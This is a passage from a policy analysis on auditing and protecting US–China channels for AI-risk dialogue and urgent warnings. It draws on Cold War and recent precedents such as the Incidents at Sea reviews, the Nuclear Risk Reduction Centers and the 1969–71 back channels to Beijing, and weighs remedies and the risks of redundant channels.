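For technical exchange, the obvious dependency to change is Beijing's approval. Suppose Beijing gave a named group of experts permission for a year of foreign contacts, instead of leaving their employers to approve each meeting. Approval would still be a single point of failure in a second audit, because Beijing could withdraw it and stop the contacts as easily as before. But failure would be less likely, because a nervous department head could no longer stop a workshop by leaving a form unsigned.

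### Replaying old shocks and ranking the weaknesses

Auditors can check the table by replaying a past rupture. If it predicts that a channel would have survived an event that closed a similar channel, the table is missing a dependency.

| Past shock | Urgent warning today | Technical exchange today |
|---|---|---|
| China's countermeasures of August 2022 | The line might work, with nobody willing to answer | The official dialogue probably stops; 4 channels continue |
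| China's border closure, 2020–23 | Continues | IDAIS and the Shanghai forum stop or move online; 3 continue |
| Change of US administration, January 2025 | Depends on who staffs the desk | The official dialogue may lapse; 4 continue |
| Purge of a senior Chinese official, if it reached He Lifeng | Telephone call lost; line uncertain | The official dialogue pauses; other participants may become cautious |

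The official dialogue would have been an obvious target in August 2022, when Beijing suspended climate talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 AI talks as one of the supports of the wider relationship, much as it had treated the climate talks. If a border closure prevented travel, though, the dialogue might continue by video. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that officials held the first meeting of a new US–China Board of Trade by video conference on 13 November.

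People who know the 2024 talks disagree about why nothing followed them. The Asia Society says the channel didn't survive the change of administration mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority. In the Brookings podcast, Ryan Hass calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. On Hass's account, better preparation might have been enough. But if the Asia Society is right, a dialogue that rests on Bessent and his small staff has much the same weakness, which the arrival of the next president will expose by January 2029 at the latest.

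An auditor can rank the weaknesses by multiplying the chance of each loss in a year by the months it would take to recover. After August 2022 the climate talks resumed within three months, while the theatre commanders' talks took 25 months. If a three-month loss has a 30 per cent chance each year and a 25-month loss has a 10 per cent chance, the expected silence is 0.9 months a year from the first and 2.5 from the second, so the rarer loss deserves more attention.

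This works for technical exchange, where a few months' delay usually does little harm. For urgent warnings, a one-night outage could matter if an incident happened that night. The warning channel therefore needs its own ranking, which should give more weight to how quickly someone would notice the fault.

### Testing people as well as lines

So far the audit relies on what people say about their channels, but a test call shows whether someone picks up. The two governments could allow each other one unannounced call a month, at any hour and on public holidays. They would also need an agreed phrase that marks the call as a test, because a false alarm between nuclear powers could be worse than a broken line. The caller would record how long it took to reach someone who could act on a real warning, rather than how long a switchboard took to answer.

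Even if the desk answered all 12 test calls in a year, it could still be missing as many as 22 per cent of calls, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The tests would also be weak evidence of whether a government would refuse a call for political reasons. The Chinese defence ministry might have answered every test call in 2022 and still turned down Austin's call in February 2023.

A harder exercise would use a realistic false alarm. According to War on the Rocks, an intelligence report invented by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. In the exercise, officials on each side could receive a similar invented report and use only their normal contacts to try to find out whether the other side was really preparing to act. This would show whom they call first and whether they all call the same person.

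Routine calls also establish regular contact before an emergency, which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) favour in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. A monthly test is an easy way to start.

Unofficial dialogues need a different test. Suppose Fu and Hass both missed one round of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, and their deputies passed on a harmless question, such as how a ministry in the other capital defines a technical term. If an official answered within a month, the deputies would seem to have access of their own. If the answer came only after someone called Fu, the auditor would have found that the channel depends on her. Conveners shouldn't all run this test in the same month, since a poor substitute may annoy the officials whose attention every channel needs. Nuclear plants stagger tests of backup equipment for a similar reason.

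### When to repeat the audit

Several rows of the table may already be out of date. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says Trump is now less able to deliver what he has promised Beijing. The new Congress, which meets in January, could also change the rules on scientific contact with China.

On 30 November the US government warned American companies that their executives, employees and families faced growing risks in China, including prosecution and bans on leaving the country. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie* (roughly, "Asset seizures, prosecutions and travel bans"), which draws on a Reuters report, says the warning imposes no sanctions. But the warning could still lead a lawyer at an American AI company to advise engineers to skip the Shanghai forum. The State Department,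 the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative issued the warning without the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue. An auditor should ask whether the Treasury disagreed with the warning or was not involved.

More changes may come soon. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and the trade truce expires on 10 January unless they extend it. A failed summit would be a reason to recheck the two official rows the same week. The removal of a lead official, a new travel rule or the loss of a large funder would call for a wider review. Otherwise, a yearly review is probably enough.

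### What an audit can miss

The public rows depend on what conveners choose to publish. The Brookings–Tsinghua row lists the people who speak in public, who may not be the ones officials listen to. The National Committee could have an excellent link to the Chinese leadership, or none. In September Beran told KPBS that the committee's next meeting would come within a couple of months and would build on whatever the two presidents said in Washington. That suggests another dependency, because the meeting would have had less to discuss if the presidents had said nothing about AI.

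The likelihoods used for ranking are guesses, and small changes can reverse the order. In the example above, lowering the chance of the 25-month loss from 10 per cent to 3 per cent reduces its expected silence to 0.75 months a year, below that of the other loss. An auditor should try a range of guesses and report which rankings stay the same. Using labels such as "likely" and "rare" may be more honest than using percentages, if everyone using the audit agrees on what the labels mean.

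Some dependencies appear only in a crisis. Fu, Xue and Yao can each reach a different official in a quiet month, but during a confrontation those officials may all be in one room with their phones off. Every channel may need the same few interpreters at once, and lawyers at several universities may tell their staff on the same day to stop replying to foreign email. Crisis exercises can reveal some of this, but people behave more calmly in them because they know their careers aren't at risk.

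### What an audit can give away

A table of weak points also shows readers what to attack, and how much this matters depends on who reads it. The Chinese leadership already knows that Chinese experts depend on its approval, but it may not know which retired American official still has influence in the White House, or which small foundation two dialogues depend on. A politician in either country who opposes all contact could use the same information, and so could a third government that wants relations between the two to worsen.

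Naming the people who carry messages is the most dangerous part of the audit. An American who is named might get awkward questions from Congress, while a Chinese expert could be investigated if her contacts in the leadership are purged, even if both governments had encouraged her work.

The audit method and any findings that anyone could reach from public pages seem safe to publish. The names of messengers, the existence of discreet lines and the results of failed tests should go only to the people who can fix the problem. Keeping everything secret would also do harm, because a convener who never hears that two dialogues share a funder can't look for a different funder.

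### Who could run one?

An intelligence officer would want to know who approves a Chinese professor's trips and whom she briefs when she gets home, so it is risky for an outsider to ask her. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. That July a revised law widened China's definition of espionage to cover more kinds of documents and data. So a Chinese institution would have to question the Chinese participants, and an American one would probably have to question the Americans.

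Brookings and Tsinghua are obvious candidates to run the audit, because they know each other and have kept their own talks going for seven years. But they would be auditing themselves. Tsinghua would have to report that too many channels rely on it, and Brookings might have to tell rival think tanks about its funders.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could coordinate the two halves. David Edelman and Xiao Qian appeared on stage together at its Geneva conference in the summer of 2026, as Edelman and Hass describe in the Brookings podcast. Beijing likes AI questions to go to the UN, but the current White House might see UNIDIR's involvement as a step toward the "global governance" it opposes. An institute in Singapore might draw fewer objections, since Singapore has good relations with both governments and has already hosted AI safety scientists from both countries. The institute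 would still need a funder neither side distrusts.

The coordinator wouldn't have to show either side the other's answers. Similarly, a cloud-computing customer may want to know whether two providers rely on the same equipment, though neither provider wants to reveal its suppliers. In 2014 a team led by Ennan Zhai at Yale described INDaaS, a system that can measure such an overlap without showing the providers each other's lists. For eight dialogues, one trusted person with two sealed lists would probably work just as well. If two dialogues shared a funder, that person could tell only their conveners.

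## What has kept channels open through a rupture, and at what cost?

An auditor who finds that two dialogues share a funder can suggest a second funder. It is harder to know what to suggest when one government's anger could close both. The best evidence for what might work comes from channels that stayed open while others closed.

### Sailors in Moscow, May 1980

In response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales, deferred most cultural and economic exchanges and kept American athletes away from the Moscow Olympics. But in May 1980 a US Navy delegation went to Moscow as planned.

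Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the Americans came close to postponing the yearly review under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the 1972 rules meant to stop the US and Soviet navies from harassing each other's ships and aircraft. In April the Americans had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered a delay, and Pentagon officials had already thought about moving the meeting to Vienna because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement because the Soviets could call it a breach and demand to renegotiate the agreement, and because the review was the proper place to complain about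 such harassment.

The review needed the consent of the same two governments as the exchanges that Carter deferred. Unlike those exchanges, it was a yearly meeting required by an agreement, and the US Navy had something to gain by attending.

The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing lavish excursions outside Moscow. Their annoyed hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Hospitality stayed modest under President Reagan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden shop in Virginia. Cutting the social programme let Washington express anger without closing the channel, but this tactic also failed eventually. In 1985 the Soviets stayed away from the talks after the Pentagon announced cuts to the social sessions, according to United Press International's *Soviets Skip Annual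 Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. The two sides agreed to look for another date.

The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) credits the agreement's early success partly to personal rapport between the admirals, and reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. Rapport probably helped, but each navy also got results when it complained. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Brookings similarly attributes the survival of its talks with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than trust.

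Covid-19 stopped the naval meeting in 2020, according to the U.S. Navy, which resumed the talks with Russia the next year.

### One academy, two policies

In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. The governing council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint seminars, workshops and new projects with the Soviet Academy for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). The first meeting cancelled was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, which 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists were due to attend. The suspension lasted until 1985.

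But in May 1980 the American academy created a committee on arms control, and in June it proposed arms control talks with Soviet scientists. The academy exempted these talks from its own ban because it considered them so important, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). The two sides held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. They had met 30 times by 2004.

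The arms-control talks were no more independent of the Soviet state than the workshops had been. The Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces a top-secret decision of 16 December 1980 in which the Communist Party's Central Committee Secretariat approved the preliminary talks. The Soviet Academy had to submit its delegates' names and instructions to the Central Committee for confirmation before sending anyone.

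So the new dialogue depended on the same two academies and the same Soviet leadership as the workshops. It could go ahead because the Americans had imposed the suspension and could choose what to exempt, and because Moscow also wanted to talk about arms control. An audit of shared dependencies would not have predicted that the dialogue could go ahead.

The five-year suspension also weakened the academy's ability to help Soviet scientists. By the mid-1980s, its council had concluded that contact with the Soviet Academy had declined so much that appeals on behalf of persecuted colleagues had little chance of succeeding. The academy restored the exchanges in 1985, while Sakharov was still in exile. It had let each scientist decide as a matter of conscience whether to make individual visits, but budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for them, reduced these too. They fell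 from 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s.

### A line that runs on standing orders

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on nuclear stability. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers kept exchanging messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that in 2022 the American centre sent 1,182 notifications under the New START treaty and received 891, more in each direction than the year before. (Rose Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States, so she is a friendly witness.)

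The line also outlasted New START. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that Russia used the line in November 2024 to warn Washington 30 minutes before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said no agreement required the warning, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. New START expired in February 2026 (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). That August, the Russian foreign ministry said it still exchanged launch notices with the United States, according to the Russian state outlet RT.

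The centres can keep working in a crisis because the two governments agreed on the formats in advance and authorised their staff to use them. A duty officer can accept each message without a minister's permission, and the operators test the line every two hours. By contrast, the treaty inspections that failed to restart in 2022 needed flights, visas and a host willing to receive the inspectors.

The centres do much less than their first advocates wanted. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the two sides also use them to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage crises, but the negotiators settled for a message service. The centres could not prevent President Putin's nuclear threats during the war, because those were deliberate and the centres exist to prevent misunderstandings. Their traffic also depends on other agreements. The American centre handled 1,004 messages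 in 2019 under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, and none in 2021, after the United States had left the treaty.

Duty officers could handle AI alerts the same way, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that its senior officials don't constantly oversee.

### Four routes to Beijing

The naval reviews, the academy talks and the centres each survived on its own. Between 1969 and 1971 the United States and China had several channels at once, and some failed while another carried the message.

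In August 1969 President Nixon asked the leaders of Pakistan and Romania, Yahya Khan and Nicolae Ceaușescu, to tell Beijing that he wanted better relations. The ambassadors' talks in Warsaw resumed the following January. In 1970 Vernon Walters, the American military attaché in Paris, tried and failed to open another line through the Chinese embassy there.

American troops entered Cambodia at the end of April 1970, and China called off the meeting planned for May in Warsaw. The Warsaw talks never resumed. That October Nixon again sent messages through Yahya and Ceaușescu. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, replied through Pakistan in December and through Romania in January. Another message through Pakistan in April 1971 led to Henry Kissinger's secret flight from there to Beijing in July. After that, the main secret channel ran through Paris, where Walters carried the messages.

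China could protest publicly by cancelling a Warsaw meeting, but not by cutting off secret messages through Yahya. Still, the channels were not fully independent, because each depended on Mao and Zhou wanting contact. The other channels shortened the silence after the Warsaw talks stopped, but nothing of substance passed for about six months.

The intermediaries also brought risks. Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and both sides apparently worried that Moscow might learn about the messages it carried. In March 1971, Pakistan's army began killing civilians on a large scale in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Nixon and Kissinger avoided criticizing Yahya publicly, partly to protect the route to China. In *The Blood Telegram* (2013), the historian Gary Bass argues that they had other routes and did not need to rely on him so heavily. If he is right, the main benefit of those other routes was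 the freedom to offend Yahya, and Nixon and Kissinger gave it up.

### Do narrow, regular meetings survive?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a standing US–China dialogue on AI risks and incidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in taking part. Under the proposal, the two sides would define AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical, industry and cybersecurity specialists.

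They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. The maritime meetings were regular and narrow, but China cancelled them in August 2022 and they did not resume until April 2024. The much broader climate talks resumed after just over three months. In this rupture, regular meetings and a narrow scope did not prevent suspension or bring an early return.

Godek and Elmgren also want to adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI. They name the maritime agreement, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Defense Telephone Link. China cancelled the first two in 2022 and declined a call meant for the telephone link in 2023. Adding military AI to all three would therefore make it depend on channels with a history of failing together.

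Their argument looks better over a longer period. China also froze military contacts in early 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the maritime talks resumed that October. Shattuck reports that the talks have continued under the second Trump administration. Officials who want to restart a regular meeting already have an agenda and a list of people to invite, so the format may help a dialogue last for decades even if it can't keep the dialogue going during a crisis.

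The condition that both sides see value seems to matter most, but it is hard to test because the usual sign that governments value a dialogue is that they keep attending. The naval agreements differed in this respect. American and Soviet officers each had complaints that the other navy could fix. Chinese officers mainly object to American ships and aircraft operating near China at all, and rules for safer encounters don't stop those operations. For AI, it would help to choose subjects on which each government needs something from the other.

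### What a small panel thought possible

Kimmel asked 13 people which subjects those might be. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six work on AI safety or take part in Track 2 talks. They rated 12 possible subjects from 1 to 5, first for the chance that an official dialogue would make progress and then for importance.

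The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything and thought the subjects more urgent. Four did best on feasibility and importance combined:

- models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
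- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel suggests starting with the weapons risks, in a working group that begins by sharing information. This seems reasonable, since neither government wants terrorists to get help with weapons, and specialists can discuss much of the subject in technical terms.

But the panel is weak evidence. Kimmel found the officials through his professional contacts, and the others through those contacts and referrals. If one of the seven officials had rated a subject 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by about 0.3, perhaps enough to move that subject past the halfway mark. Ratings from former American officials also can't show what Beijing would accept.

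Cooperation that makes progress in ordinary times may not survive a crisis. Under the software proposal, either government might stop sharing its list of unfixed weaknesses as soon as relations worsened, because the other could use the list to break into computers. In July 2024 China suspended official talks on arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries could still make progress on nuclear risk because the presidents could take it up after the arms-control officials had stopped meeting.

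### Seven remedies

No single remedy makes a channel safe, because each removes only some of the things it needs.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Third-country venue | The need for a rival's visa | Exit control; the host's consent |
| Online meetings | All travel | Approval to take part; fear of eavesdropping |
| Trained deputies | Dependence on one person | Dependence on that person's institution |
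| Spread funding | Dependence on one funder | Government approval |
| Multilateral bodies | The need for the rivals to invite each other | Each government's consent |
| Standing visas | A new application for every trip | Cancellation; exit control |
| Promise to exempt a channel | The expectation that it will be a target | Either side's ability to break the promise |

A third-country venue also has a political advantage. In 1980 Vienna appealed to Pentagon officials because their delegation would not have had to visit Moscow just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the host may want something in return, as Pakistan did in 1971.

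Online meetings help keep a timetable going when people can't travel. Judging by the risk reduction centres, governments don't need meetings of any kind for warnings.

Deputies need practice as well as introductions. The navies had an advantage because different admirals led the delegations over the years, so both sides were used to dealing with a newcomer. A professor's deputy may wait ten years for a chance to lead unless the professor sometimes skips a meeting. A deputy from another institution gives more protection, but may not want to be second to someone else.

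Money from several funders would have softened the National Science Foundation's cuts. The National Research Council also reports that reviews of the Soviet exchanges found that unsteady funding had harmed them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that private foundations can pay for research cooperation without a diplomatic agreement or political sponsorship. This is largely true for an American professor, but her Chinese partner still needs permission. Each extra funder also requires its own reports and has its own priorities, which can take much of a small convener's time.

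The best multilateral example is the two-week Scientific Forum in Hamburg, which American and Soviet scientists both attended in the same weeks as the academy's suspension. It was held under the 1975 Helsinki agreement between European and North American states. The American delegate raised Sakharov's case in his closing speech, and nobody walked out. An all-night session produced a final statement that supported human rights in general terms but did not mention Sakharov. Multilateral meetings often give rivals a place to meet but produce vague statements. Brookings recommends overlapping bilateral and multilateral work on AI, which would let each make up for some of the other's limits.

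Standing visas would spare conveners months of uncertainty, but governments use visas to control what visitors do. In the early 1980s American officials used them to limit which laboratories Soviet scientists could enter and what they could discuss there. A visa valid for several years but only for named meetings might be an acceptable compromise. It would still offer little protection if the governments quarreled, since the Chinese scholars lost their visas even though those were valid for ten years.

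Shattuck wants Washington and Beijing to promise in advance not to cancel or suspend important dialogues as a countermeasure. This is the only remedy aimed directly at retaliation. Beijing would give up a useful threat, so it would probably want something in return, perhaps on Taiwan. A smaller promise, to keep receiving incident alerts while other talks are suspended, might be easier to get.

The naval review suggests that such promises work best when breaking them has serious consequences. Cifrino's argument succeeded because missing one meeting might have endangered the whole agreement. An AI agreement could let either side stop sending alerts if the other stops answering them. That would give both a reason to keep answering, but one missed reply could then end all warnings.

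### Can spare channels do harm?

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended the duplication that administrators usually call waste. He argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts if several parts can do the same job and fail independently. Reformers who remove every duplicate may save money but leave the organisation unable to survive a single error.

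The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave his argument some support. The United States put its forces on high alert and needed to tell Russia that the alert was not directed at it. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent the message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. The State Department ran the centre, and damage to the Pentagon did not affect it.

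Scott Sagan of Stanford University made the opposing case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites, he described three ways extra protection can backfire. It can introduce new common-mode errors, lead people to neglect a job because they assume someone else is doing it, and encourage a system's owners to take more risks because the system seems safer.

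The first problem is that an added safeguard can itself cause a failure. In 1966 a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, a new dialogue could shut down the others if one participant turned out to be a spy and Beijing responded by freezing them all. If each dialogue had a 2 per cent chance a year of causing such a scandal (an invented figure), the yearly chance of a general freeze would be about 10 per cent with five dialogues and about 22 per cent with twelve.

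Wrongly relying on someone else to act is especially dangerous with warnings. A Treasury official might assume that the incident desk has sent an alert, while the desk assumes that Bessent has telephoned. A similar mistake may have occurred in 1995, when Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers watching the radar, for reasons nobody has established, and President Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. A simple precaution is to make one office responsible for each alert and require it to keep trying, by any available line, until the other side acknowledges it.

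Chinese officials have raised the third problem. According to American officials, their Chinese counterparts compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage drivers to speed, because American commanders might operate closer to China if they trusted a hotline to keep an accident from escalating. It is hard to say whether anyone has taken a risk for that reason. AI developers could make a similar mistake by treating the incident channel as a substitute for testing.

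Landau and Sagan disagree less than they seem to, since both think the value of a spare channel depends on its independence. For AI, Landau's argument is strongest for urgent warnings, which have only one purpose-built channel. A second, run separately, could greatly reduce the chance that a warning fails to get through. Sagan's warning applies more to technical exchange, which already has five channels. A sixth that relied on the same Chinese approval as the others would add little protection and create one more chance of a scandal.

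### When a government wants silence

The strongest objection to all this work is that a government determined to break off contact can still close every channel. Beijing could order every employer to refuse permission, cancel visas and stop answering messages. Moving the workshop to Geneva or training a deputy would make no difference. On this view, conveners are spending money to protect channels from small quarrels but not from the large ones, which matter most.

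Ruptures are often partial. Carter's government punished Moscow but still sent its sailors there, and the American academy banned workshops while starting arms-control talks. In 2022 China cut eight kinds of contact but left others open, including the Track 2 meetings that later helped restore the military talks. Russia suspended New START but kept sending launch notices. In each case the government or academy had reasons to keep some contact. The remedies help most when a channel might otherwise close by accident or because of one official's caution.

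These examples can't show how common partial ruptures are, because a search for surviving channels finds only ruptures that some channels survived. A rare total rupture could also matter more than twenty partial ones if it came just before a war. Protecting channels against partial ruptures is still worthwhile, particularly when it requires only finding a second funder or paying for a deputy to travel.

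Contact can continue even after a complete break in relations. The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran since that year. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the United States sent Iran a message within hours through the Swiss embassy's encrypted fax machine, according to The Wall Street Journal, and Iran replied the same way. If the United States and China broke off relations, another state could carry AI alerts between them, as long as both governments still wanted to receive them. Its diplomats would need to know in advance which office to call in each capital.
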